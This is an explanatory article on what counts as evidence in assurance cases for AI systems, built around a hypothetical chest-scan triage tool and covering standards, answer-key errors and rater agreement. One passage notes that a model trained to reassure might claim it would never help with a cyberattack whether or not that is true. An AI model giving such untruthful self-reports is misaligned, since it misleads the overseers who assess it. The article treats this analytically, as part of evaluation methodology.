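# Evidence in assurance cases for AI systems: what counts as objective, repeatable and recorded

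## Assurance cases and the place of evidence in them

An assurance case is a set of claims, arguments and evidence that gives grounds for confidence that a system has a stated property, such as security, fairness or reliability, in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. A developer usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to deploy the system, and a regulator, auditor or customer reviews it. The practice developed in nuclear power, defence and other industries where failures can kill people, and has since spread to artificial intelligence.

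Every assurance case rests on evidence, such as test reports, datasets, design documents and operating logs. How far anyone should believe the case depends on what counts as evidence and how much that evidence supports.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact or other information offered for or against a claim. An artefact is anything that people produce while building or using the system and can keep and examine. An argument is the reasoning that explains why evidence or other claims support a claim. Most cases have several layers. The main claim rests on narrower claims, which may rest on still narrower ones, and the lowest claims rest directly on evidence.

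Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, separates two kinds of step in this structure. A reasoning step leads from claims to a broader claim. An evidential step leads from evidence to a claim, and a reviewer has to judge whether the documents and measurements are good enough to treat the claim as fact.

Three standards bodies, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022), define an assurance case as an auditable artefact with a "convincing and sound argument for a claim on the basis of tangible evidence". They use "sound" in the logician's sense, meaning that the premises are true and the conclusion must follow from them. Rushby, however, describes the arguments in assurance cases as generally inductive. The premises strongly support the conclusion but do not prove it, because nobody can test every path through a program of even moderate size or foresee every circumstance it will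 meet. Rushby proposes making every reasoning step a strict deduction, so that all the doubt about a case would lie in the evidential steps and depend on the quality of the evidence. Rushby calls this proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible.

The 2022 ISO/IEC/IEEE standard contains no requirements on that quality. It specifies the structure of a case and leaves readers to judge whether the evidence suffices. Under the standard, each item of evidence should come with information about its scope, its uncertainty (including how credible the source is) and the assumptions behind it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) treats the scope of the whole case as a separate component, since an argument may hold for one group of users or one set of safeguards and fail for another. It also places the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as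 unsafe until the developer shows otherwise with a convincing argument.

Two graphical notations are in common use. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, presents a case as a diagram of goals, strategies for meeting them and items of evidence, and emphasizes overall structure. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the safety consultancy Adelard, uses a similar diagram but gives more room to the written justification of each step.

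### From reactors to AI

British nuclear engineers began to write safety cases for reactor designs in the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and regulators drafted rules requiring hazardous sites to produce what was essentially a safety case. Offshore oil and gas stayed under an older permit system until an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who conducted the inquiry, recommended safety cases, and Rushby reports that within a decade of their adoption reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%.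 The fall alone does not show that safety cases caused it. Buhl and colleagues find little empirical evidence that the method works, although most practitioners consider it effective.

The early nuclear safety cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s Britain considered switching to an American type of reactor that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown. The engineers on the safety case found no good way to fit computer systems into a narrative, so they required an explicit argument for why the evidence met the goals. The argument could still be hard to find. Researchers who studied industrial safety cases in the 1990s had to annotate and cross-reference them to extract it, and the hierarchical structure and the notations came out of attempts to fix this. Britain's Ministry of Defence defined a safety case as a structured argument,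 supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in one particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still uses this definition.

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, became interested in safety cases around 2024. The UK AI Security Institute set a research agenda on them that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors read a company's internal safety cases and analyses as well as its raw evaluation results.

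Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that much of this work uses the name but leaves out parts of the method. In one published sketch, the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They also object to cases that a developer assembles only at release, from tests that found no problem. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one step among many. A case without that history can become what safety engineers call paper safety, a document that rubber-stamps a conclusion.

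### The ICO and Turing definition

Assurance cases had already appeared in British data protection guidance on AI. In 2018 the government asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees data protection in the UK, and The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to write guidance on explaining AI decisions. They published *Explaining decisions made with AI* on 20 May 2020 as good-practice advice, not a statutory code. It is for organisations that use AI to make or support decisions about individuals, such as loans or diagnoses. These organisations may also have to explain what they did to make the system fair and safe while designing and running it. The guidance's last annexe presents assurance cases as a way to organise the records of that work.

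In the ICO's *Annexe 5*, an assurance case starts from high-level goals such as safety or fairness. Claims are the properties the system needs to reach those goals, and arguments link the claims to evidence. Evidence is the collection of artefacts and documentation that supports the claims. *Annexe 5* defines a body of evidence as "objective, demonstrable, and repeatable information recorded during production and use of a system".

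An example in the same annexe shows how easily an argument can be left out. The claim is that a system is sufficiently robust. The argument is that its developers trained it on perturbed and adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) to imitate harsh real-world conditions, and the evidence would be proof that they did so. But a statement about what the developers did is itself a claim. To conclude that the system is sufficiently robust, a reader also needs a reason to think that this kind of training makes it robust enough for the conditions it will meet, and a training record cannot provide that reason.

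Six words in the definition need examination: objective, demonstrable, repeatable, recorded, production and use. The annexe contains no definition of any of them.

- "Objective" seems to rule out opinion, yet the correct answer for a medical scan is often a doctor's opinion, and the Object Management Group's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2018) admits expert judgement as a basis for evidence.
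- "Demonstrable" leaves open to whom. The ICO and the Turing allow an organisation to keep sensitive evidence in a repository that only assessors and auditors can enter, so the person whom a decision affects may never see it.
- "Repeatable" suits a test, which someone can run again. It suits a log of last Tuesday's events much less well.
- "Recorded" excludes whatever the staff know and never wrote down.
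- "Production" can mislead software engineers, for whom a system "in production" is one in live service. Beside "use", the word has to mean the building of the system.
- "Use" brings in information that does not exist until people rely on the system.

The ICO is reviewing *Explaining decisions made with AI*, its 2020 guidance with The Alan Turing Institute, because the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025. According to a notice on the guidance's web page, the text may change. The ICO is also developing a code of practice on AI (ICO, 2026). The planned guidance listed on its *Technology* page includes an update on automated decision-making, due in winter 2026, but no replacement for the 2020 guidance. Developers who want to follow the annexe's approach can now use the *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, an open-source tool from The Alan Turing Institute and the University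 of York.

### Cases and checklists

The ICO and the Turing contrast assurance cases with an older style of governance, in which an organisation applies general standards and ticks boxes after the event. Early safety standards prescribed methods of construction, such as Rushby's example of drilling rivet holes rather than punching them. Later standards shifted towards evidence. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, contains 71 objectives for the most critical software, and developers use plans, reviews, test results and other documents to show that they have met them.

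DO-178C does not state why its objectives should together be enough, though the committee that wrote it presumably had a reason. This makes it harder for a developer to use a different method, because the developer must explain why the new method satisfies the safety objectives without a stated rationale for the old methods to compare it with. NASA's Langley Research Center eventually reconstructed the implicit argument as an assurance case, and a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) documents the project.

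An assurance case must include the reason its evidence supports its claims. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case concern an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough. Showing that the design follows a standard or that the team ran the best available tests is not sufficient. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal from the Alan Turing Institute to the Council of Europe, makes justification a separate stage of work. After setting its goals and gathering its records, a team has to justify that the evidence is sufficient for the claims, which can expose weaknesses in the case.

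Leslie and colleagues imagine a team that claims stakeholders approved a design choice and cites a report on the consultation. In fact, the stakeholders only received letters with the plans and had a week to object, and the team took silence as approval. The report would probably satisfy a checklist's consultation item, but in an assurance case somebody has to explain why a week's silence amounts to approval.

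Standards do have an advantage over a case written for a single system, because many experts scrutinise them and years of use test them. Rushby, writing in 2015, noted that investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements that the software correctly carried out. A one-off case may have no readers beyond its developers and a regulator, and people tend to look for information that confirms what they already think. Rushby therefore recommends that developers start from templates that the wider community has examined, and adapt them. Feakins and colleagues, however, reject a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because the method depends on fitting the argument to the system and its context.

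### An example: sorting chest scans

Suppose a hospital takes chest scans faster than its radiologists can read them. It is considering a tool that analyses each new scan and puts the urgent ones at the front of the queue. A scan is urgent if it shows a finding, such as a collapsed lung, that a doctor should act on quickly. The tool misses an urgent scan when it leaves the scan in the ordinary queue, where hours may pass before anyone looks at it. The useful claim, which the hospital wants to establish and the assurance case needs to be true, is that the tool misses at most 2% of urgent scans at that hospital.

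The hospital and the tool are invented, but ISO (2025) has issued guidance for developers, healthcare organisations and regulators on assurance cases for real health software. A real case would be much larger than the tree below and would include an argument connecting each numbered claim to its evidence.

- Main claim: the tool misses at most 2% of urgent chest scans at this hospital.
  - Argument: a low miss rate in a test carries over to the hospital if the test scans resemble the hospital's scans, the supplier marked the tool against correct answers, the hospital runs the version that the supplier tested, and performance has not slipped since.
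    - Claim 1: the tool missed few urgent scans in the test.
      - Evidence: the test report, which records 6 misses among 600 urgent scans, and the tool's output for each scan.
    - Claim 2: the test scans resemble the scans that this hospital takes.
      - Evidence: the place, date and machine for each test scan, beside the same details for a sample of the hospital's own.
    - Claim 3: the answers against which the supplier marked the tool were correct.
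      - Evidence: written readings by radiologists who had not seen the tool's output.
    - Claim 4: the hospital runs the version that the supplier tested, with the same settings.
      - Evidence: the supplier's version history and the hospital's installation record.
    - Claim 5: the tool has missed no larger a share of urgent scans since installation than it did in the test.
      - Evidence: the tool's logs, together with the radiologists' later readings of the same scans.

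The measured claim, which the evidence directly supports, is that the tool missed 6 of 600 urgent scans in a test. The useful claim is about the hospital's own scans, most of which it has not yet taken. Statistical inference from the test scans to the hospital's scans gives little support for the useful claim unless the other claims hold. Even if every figure in the test report is accurate, the supplier may have collected the scans at a specialist clinic with newer machines, or updated the tool a week after the test.

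The records for the first four claims can all exist by the day the tool goes live, but the records for the fifth cannot exist until later. When the hospital decides whether to install the tool, it therefore has no evidence for the fifth claim and can only plan how to collect it.

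## When a record becomes evidence for a claim

The hospital considering the scan-sorting tool may hold thousands of records about it, such as contracts, error logs and emails from the supplier, but few of them play any part in the assurance case. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a format for exchanging assurance cases between software tools. It comes from the Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that writes standards for the computer industry. Under the 2012 version of SACM, a document becomes evidence only when somebody asserts that it supports a particular claim.

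A record becomes evidence when someone uses it to support a claim, much as a kitchen knife becomes an exhibit when a lawyer offers it in court to prove something. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) make the same distinction in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, where a record without a link to a claim is only data.

OMG separates the document from its meaning, the state of affairs a reader takes it to record, and from its relation to a claim, which it may support or challenge. People can dispute the statement that a document supports a claim, because that statement is true or false, while the document itself is neither. The hospital's installation record, for example, is a file with a date and a version number. Somebody has to read it as showing that the hospital installed that version on that day, and then assert that this supports Claim 4, that the hospital runs the version the supplier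 tested. A reviewer can accept the file as genuine and still reject the assertion, perhaps because the supplier updates the tool remotely. *Understanding* (2026), which relates assurance cases to the philosopher Elgin's theory of knowledge, likewise says that the claims attached to evidence should interpret it and not merely list it.

OMG rates a document's accuracy and completeness separately from the relevance and strength of its support for a claim, so an accurate and complete test report can still be irrelevant. The same record can also be evidence for or against several claims. The report of 6 misses in 600 scans supports the claim that the tool misses at most 2% of urgent scans, and it refutes any claim that the tool never misses one. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) describes a single equality impact assessment that supports two claims, provided that the case points to the right part of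 it for each. If somebody withdraws a record, the team has to find and reassess every claim that relied on it.

OMG uses "evidence" to mean only what people have put forward, so a supplier could keep an embarrassing log out of the evidence by never citing it. But "evidence" can also mean whatever bears on the truth of a claim, and in that sense a log full of misses weakens the claim whether or not it appears in the case. OMG's definition does no harm as long as reviewers can put records forward too. The format allows this, since a document can challenge a claim, but it cannot ensure that anyone looks for such records. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend a systematic search for reasons to doubt a case, which can include writing a countercase that argues for the opposite of its main claim. A team that had to argue that the tool misses more than 2% of urgent scans would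 have a reason to check the log.

### What the definitions admit

The ICO and the Turing also count a record as evidence only if it supports a claim, but their definition adds conditions such as objectivity and repeatability.

The 2012 version of SACM is much more permissive. OMG describes evidence as information, based on established fact or expert judgement, that someone presents to show that a claim is true. Anything that supports the claim can count, including expert testimony and test results. The glossary definition is a little narrower and uses the phrase "information or objective artifacts". By 2018 OMG had cut "information or" from the glossary, leaving only objective artefacts, but its general description of evidence still allowed expert judgement and testimony. OMG did not explain how the two fit together. A signed statement is an artefact, but recording an opinion in one may not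 make the opinion more objective.

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines evidence as "data referred to by an argument that validates the given claim". Its examples are the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits. Under this definition too, evidence is a role that data has only if an argument refers to it.

If a senior radiologist works with the tool for a week and concludes that it is safe, her opinion can be evidence under SACM. ISO/IEC/IEEE neither list nor exclude testimony, so she might have to present her week as an inspection. The ICO and the Turing would at least want a record of that week. Whether a professional judgement can be objective is a separate question.

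The definitions also differ on whether evidence can come from outside the system's own history. Only the ICO and the Turing confine evidence to what people record while building or using the system. Read literally, this limit excludes a published trial of a similar tool, which would count as evidence under SACM. The literal reading is probably too narrow even for the scan-sorting case, because Claim 2, that the test scans resemble the hospital's own, depends on details of scans the hospital took before it had the tool.

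A less obvious disagreement is over whether evidence can fail to support a claim. Under SACM, a person only has to offer a record in support of a claim, so weak evidence still counts. The word "validates" in the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition suggests that evidence has to succeed, which would exclude a test too small to show anything or a log that counted against the claim. SACM's wording is more useful to reviewers, who need to be able to say that a piece of evidence is poor. The companion standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), lists the relevance and trustworthiness of evidence among the sources of uncertainty in a case, which makes sense only if evidence can be inadequate.

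The evidence needed also depends on the reviewer. According to *Ethical Assurance*, a reviewer who trusts the developer may accept a plain statement as evidence without asking for documents. For example, an internal team might accept a colleague's word that the settings have not changed, while an outside auditor would want to see the configuration file.

### Direct, primary and original

The 2012 version of SACM uses three distinctions to describe a piece of evidence, all of which family historians would recognise. OMG illustrates the evaluation of evidence with the Genealogical Proof Standard. All three distinctions also apply to AI systems, though imperfectly.

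Direct evidence is enough to establish a claim on its own, while indirect evidence needs further information. If the claim is that the hospital runs version 3.1 of the tool, a version number read from the hospital's own server is direct evidence. An invoice for version 3.1 is indirect, because a reader also has to know that the hospital installed what it bought. OMG gives indirect evidence less weight, since each extra record is another chance for error. The same record can be direct evidence for one claim and indirect evidence for another. The test report is direct evidence that the tool missed 6 of 600 scans, but indirect evidence of how it will perform on the scans the hospital takes next year.

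*Primary or secondary information.* Information is primary if someone in a position to know first-hand recorded it at or near the time of the event, or if an official with a duty to keep accurate records wrote it down. A radiologist who finds a collapsed lung in the ordinary queue and notes it at once produces primary information. A manager's account of the incident, written two months later from conversations with staff, is secondary. The tool's log is primary information about the tool's outputs because it immediately records where the tool put each scan. But the tool can't detect its own misses, so the log contains no information about its errors until somebody adds the radiologists' readings.

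An original source contributes information that does not come from an earlier record, while a derived source copies, transcribes or summarises one. When testers try to provoke a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, the full transcript is an original source, and another language model's summary of it is derived. OMG reports that lawyers treat a copy of a primary record as secondary, while others consider the information unchanged. The lawyers' rule would make almost all digital files secondary, because staff routinely copy logs, even though an exact copy loses no information.

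The three labels are independent. For example, the tool's output for each test scan is an original source of primary information, but it supports the hospital's main claim only indirectly. A reviewer should not always prefer the original source, because no single output shows a miss rate. The claim about 6 misses in 600 needs a derived table that counts the misses, and the reviewer needs the original outputs to check that count.

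### From a measured claim to a useful claim

The distinction between measured and useful claims comes from Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0. The evidence first supports a claim about "something measured", which states what the evidence is. A further argument then leads to a claim about "something useful", which states what the evidence means.

Bloomfield and Rushby's standard example comes from conventional software. The measured claim is that engineers tested a program against its requirements and that the tests exercised its code to a demanding standard. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. Bloomfield and Rushby require a theory of testing to connect the two claims by explaining why such tests would have exposed unreachable code. Specialists can develop and check the theory outside the case, but the case has to show that the theory is credible,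 that it suits this system and that its conditions hold. The measured claim also needs evidence that the testers ran the real system, carried out the procedure correctly and marked the results by a trustworthy method.

In the scan-sorting example, the tool's output alone cannot establish the measured claim of 6 misses in 600, because it shows where each scan went but not whether the scan was urgent. Claim 3, that the answers used for marking were correct, is therefore part of this first step.

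The second step relies on the statistics of sampling. The miss rate in a random sample tends to be close to the rate in the population it came from, and larger samples tend to be closer. If the tool really missed 2% of urgent scans, a random sample of 600 would contain 12 misses on average, and only about 4% of such samples would contain 6 or fewer. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that the tool misses less than 2% of urgent scans in whatever population the supplier sampled.

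That population is not the hospital's, so Claim 2 must give a reason to think the two are alike. Somebody must first decide which similarities matter, such as the make of the machine, the age of the patients or the mix of findings. The step also needs Claims 4 and 5, which cover the installed version and its performance since.

Bloomfield and Rushby keep Rushby's aim of strict deduction for such steps, but only where it is possible. Here it probably never will be, since nobody can list every way two sets of scans might differ. For a case still under development, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a claim that reads "something missing here", with no evidence under it, so that the gap stays visible. They later allow a gap to remain in a finished case if reviewers have examined it and judged the risk small.

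The second step tends to be harder for AI than for older software. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems built with machine learning may lack the design and structure that could support claims about them. An engineer can explain why a hand-written rule will treat scans from old and new machines alike, but there is often no such explanation for a trained network. The argument then has to rely more on how closely the test conditions match those in the hospital.

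Wording the measured claim carefully can expose a mistake before the second step begins. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked its statisticians where to add armour to its aircraft. Planes that came back damaged had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot on the fuselage, 1.55 on the fuel system and 1.11 on the engines. Every plane in the data had survived. As Bloomfield and Rushby retell the story, the correct measured claim was therefore that the fuselage could take the heaviest damage without bringing the plane down, not that it most needed armour. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armour where the holes were fewest, because planes with heavy damage there had not returned.

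The hospital could make the same error with Claim 5. Suppose that, to save time, radiologists check the tool's work only on scans that it moved to the front of the queue. They would find no misses, because a missed scan is one that the tool left in the ordinary queue. They would have measured only that the tool missed nothing among the scans it marked as urgent, which would be true however many urgent scans it left in the ordinary queue.

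Evidence can also make a claim with several parts more probable without supporting every part. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a playing card. Learning that a card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but learning that the card is an ace does not make it more likely to be red. Similarly, a good result on scans from new machines raises the probability that the tool works on both new and old machines, but provides no evidence about its performance on the old ones. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask for support for each part of a compound claim.

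### Hard cases

Many assurance cases include some kinds of record even though it is unclear what they prove. Asking which claim each kind directly supports removes most of this uncertainty.

A policy document is direct evidence that an organisation adopted a rule. Suppose the hospital's policy is that a radiologist must read every scan in the ordinary queue within four hours. The policy is enough to support the claim that the hospital has a limit on waiting times. To support the claim that a missed scan waits no more than four hours, the hospital needs the times at which radiologists opened the scans, because the policy shows only what should happen.

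A certificate shows that a certifier reached a conclusion, usually about a particular product or process on a particular date. It is a derived source, because the conclusion rests on audit records that the hospital may never see. To argue from a certificate to safety, a case also needs the premise that whatever meets the standard is safe enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out this form of argument: the system follows a framework, and no system that follows the framework poses an unacceptable risk. The paper describes compliance as a proxy for acceptable safety that emphasises auditability and institutional acceptance more than demonstrated risk reduction. The premise about the framework needs evidence that a certificate does not contain.

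Model cards are short documents in which developers describe a model's intended uses, training data and test results. A card is normally a derived source on the model's performance, because it contains the developer's summary of the results, but it is an original and direct source on what the developer told its customers. If the card for the scan-sorting tool states that nobody tested the tool on children, the card is good evidence that the supplier gave a warning. It is also fairly good evidence that the tests did not cover children, since a supplier has little reason to invent a gap in its testing.

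A benchmark score for an earlier version is direct evidence about that version. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar case, in which engineers validated their method of marking test results against the previous version of a system. The requirements have changed a little since then, and success against the old ones shows nothing about the new ones, so the evidence can't distinguish the claim from its opposite. They conclude that it has no value without further information about what changed. The same problem arises if the supplier retrains the scan-sorting tool after the test, because the old score would be 6 misses in 600 whether the new version was better or worse. If the supplier's last ten updates barely moved the score, the record of those updates is the further information needed, and the case should cite it.

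The problem is common because AI systems change often. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on language models from other companies, which may update them without notice. They also describe a more defensible use of earlier versions. A developer infers that a new version of a model is safe because two older versions have been in safe use for more than a year and the new one does at least as well on the same safety benchmarks. This inference draws on tests of the new version itself, but it still depends on how well the benchmarks cover the ways that version might differ.

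A model's own account of its behaviour is the strangest case. The tool might add a sentence to each scan explaining its ranking, or a chatbot might say, when asked, that it would never help with a cyberattack. The text is an artefact and direct evidence that the model produced those words. It resembles testimony, which SACM admits from experts, but a court or a hospital has reasons to trust an expert, such as training and a record of being right. A model's account needs equivalent support. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's test, its value as evidence depends on how likely the same words would be if the claim were false. A model trained to produce reassuring answers might give the chatbot's reply whether or not it was true. The reply becomes informative if testers have compared many such replies with what the model does when someone asks for help with an attack, and found that they match, though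 most of the support for the claim would then come from the comparison.

### Seven families of evidence

Lee and colleagues studied what people who write about AI safety cases use as evidence. They found 1,235 papers by searching four digital libraries and 807 more by following citations from nine well-known papers. They removed duplicates and papers that did not fit, then added 46 by tracing the references of those that remained. At least two team members checked each decision. They then scored 123 papers on eleven questions about relevance, method and clarity, and dropped the 11 that averaged below 2 out of 5, leaving 112 studies collected by August 2025. A few of these concern safety cases in general, not AI.

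From these they drew seven families of evidence. The examples for the scan-sorting tool below are additions.

| Family | What it contains | Example for the scan-sorting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Tests, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, user studies | The test on 600 urgent scans |
| Comparative | Benchmarks and comparisons with people or older systems | Miss rates for the tool and for radiologists on the same scans |
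| Model-based | Risk estimates from probability models and simulations | A simulation of how long missed scans wait |
| Expert-derived | Structured judgements, scenario exercises, forecasts | Doctors' estimates of the harm from a two-hour delay |
| Formal | Mathematical proofs about software | A proof that the queue software never loses a scan |
| Operational | Logs, reports of changing performance, audit trails, approval records | The log of the tool's outputs since installation |
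| Mechanistic | Analyses of what inside a model produces its behaviour | A map of the image regions that most affected each ranking |

Lee and colleagues list about 40 studies that explicitly use empirical evidence and only six that use mechanistic evidence. They assigned some studies to families of evidence that those studies don't name, and they acknowledge that this could introduce bias.

The families mostly sort evidence by its source: a test, an expert, a proof, a risk model or a system in service. Comparative evidence is an exception because it is named for showing that one system does better or worse than another. A test of the tool against radiologists is both empirical and comparative. Mechanistic evidence is a partial exception because its purpose is to explain why a model behaves as it does. Proofs about parts of a system appear under both the mechanistic and formal headings. The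 operational family is not defined purely by source either, because it includes approval records, which a manager may sign before the system has operated. Lee and colleagues say they never meant the categories to be exclusive.

Knowing which family a piece of evidence belongs to is still useful because it helps identify what to check. For tests, Lee and colleagues would ask whether the data resembles real use, and for proofs, whether the program proved correct matches the one that runs. But knowing the family does not establish what the evidence proves. A proof that the queue never loses a scan does not help in deciding whether the tool recognises a collapsed lung, even though a formal proof sounds stronger than a doctor's estimate.

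The review also found three recurring shortcomings that weaken the link between evidence and claim. Many cases include an argument that a system is no worse than some baseline but don't specify how safe the baseline is or how much worse would be too much. A claim by the hospital that its tool misses no more urgent scans than the present sorting method would be useful only if that method is acceptable. Many cases also cite tests and audits without stating how recent or independent they are, how much they cover, whether others could reproduce them, or how they connect to the claims. At most 10% of the studies link claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment, so most cases of this kind would contain no evidence for Claim 5.

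Lee and colleagues give a number only for this last finding. For the others they write "frequently" and "many", which makes it hard to judge how common the problems are. Their sample of 112 is also mostly research papers (40 journal articles, 35 preprints and 31 conference papers), so developers' internal safety cases may be better or worse.

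## What makes evidence objective

Under the ICO and Turing definition, information must be objective to count as evidence, and "objective" has at least three meanings. Evidence is *factual* if it concerns something people can observe or measure. It is *mechanical* if the result does not depend on the assessor's discretion, as with a count. It is *independent* if whoever produced it has no stake in the result.

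The 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the international vocabulary for quality management, uses "objective" in the factual sense. It defines objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something", which people can obtain by observation, measurement, test or other means. Under this definition, a supplier's test of its own product qualifies, and so does an inspector's observation, even if it involved a lot of judgment.

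A record can have one of these properties and lack another, as some possible records about the scan-sorting tool show.

| Record | Factual | Mechanical | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's automatic count of scans that the tool marked urgent | Yes | Yes | No |
| An outside radiologist's reading of one scan | Yes | No | Yes |
| An outside ethicist's opinion that a 2% miss rate is acceptable | No | No | Yes |
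| The supplier's "safety score", with ten points for each policy it has adopted | Only as a count of policies | Yes | No |

A record that lacks one property still has some value, but a reviewer should check it differently. The reviewer should compare the supplier's count with the raw log and have someone else repeat the radiologist's reading.

### Wrong answer keys

Marking is the hard part of making evidence about AI systems objective. A program can mark thousands of outputs against an answer key without using discretion, but someone has to write the key. Testers call the answers they treat as correct the ground truth, and these are sometimes wrong.

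*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations collected from physicists. The agents had to give numerical answers, because using a language model to compare formulas would have added another source of error. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several problems wrong, but the physicists who had supplied those problems then found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected the errors, the model's answers to those problems were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

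Older tests have the same problem on a larger scale. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six widely used physics benchmarks. For each apparent error, they decided whether the model was wrong, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the question or its key was defective. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, they found the model wrong in only 4 of 152 cases. In one of the other cases, the key gave the tension in a rope as √6P/18 and the model answered P/(3√6). The marking was entirely mechanical, and the program gave the model zero even though the two expressions are equal.

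The audit also shows how correcting an answer key can introduce a new bias. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% (equivalent to about 95 correct answers out of 202) to 78.7% (about 91 out of 116). It rose only because the auditors removed 86 questions. They had good reason to remove defective questions, but on this benchmark they examined only those that the model had failed on every attempt. Defective questions stayed in if any of the model's answers matched the key, so the corrected score is probably somewhat too high.

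The hospital's supplier could make the same mistake. If its radiologists reread only the 6 scans that the tool missed, the miss rate can only fall, because they may decide that some were not urgent but would not find urgent scans that the first readers had overlooked. If there were six overlooked scans and the tool left them all in the ordinary queue, the true result would be 12 misses in 606, almost exactly the 2% limit. To check the key fairly, the radiologists should also reread a random sample of the scans that the tool seemed to sort correctly.

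### Raters who disagree

Competent experts in medicine may go on disagreeing, whereas an expert in physics can usually recognise an error once someone points it out. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed a dataset in which 186 physicians judged whether AI replies to health questions met set criteria. Two to five physicians judged each of 29,511 cases, and they split on 22.5% of them. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite research that puts disagreement among radiologists at roughly 30–40%.

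Differences in how strictly physicians judge explain little of the disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in judgements and the criterion for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on borderline ones. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when a case lacked context or had ambiguous wording, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. Test designers can therefore prevent a little of the disagreement by supplying the missing information, but missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

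When experts disagree, testers need a rule for setting the answer key, and the rule affects the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a language model whose marks agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, and cites this as a sign of how far apparent reliability depends on the reference standard. The scan-sorting test has the same weakness. If one radiologist's opinion is enough to make a scan urgent, more borderline scans will count as urgent than if two out of three have to agree, and the tool will probably miss more of them. The test report should therefore state the rule and include each radiologist's reading.

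### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer. It can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two radiologists each read the same 100 scans.

| | Second radiologist: urgent | Second radiologist: not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist: urgent | 5 | 5 |
| First radiologist: not urgent | 5 | 85 |

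They agree on 90 of the 100 scans, which sounds good. But each called only 10 scans urgent, so they would often have agreed even if they had picked those 10 at random. By chance, both would call a scan urgent 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and not urgent 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), for a total of 82%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

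Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each radiologist had called half the scans urgent and they still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8. The value of 0.44 better reflects the problem in the table, where the radiologists agree on only 5 of the 15 scans that either called urgent.

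*BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, reports both raw agreement and kappa. Two human reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 marking decisions, with a kappa of 0.82. A language model agreed with one of them on 89.5%, with a kappa of 0.69. The five-point gap in raw agreement means that the model disagreed with that reviewer almost twice as often as the other human did.

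Neither measure can show that the raters are right. Two radiologists with the same training might overlook the same small collapsed lung and still have a kappa of 1. To find that error, the hospital would need information from outside the readings, such as a later scan or what happened to the patient.

### Language models as graders

Developers often use language models to mark the outputs of other models, because human marking is slow and expensive. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 such graders the way an exam board might test its examiners. Each marked 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven also marked 1,400 English essays, but the provider of the twelfth restricted access to it partway through the study. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

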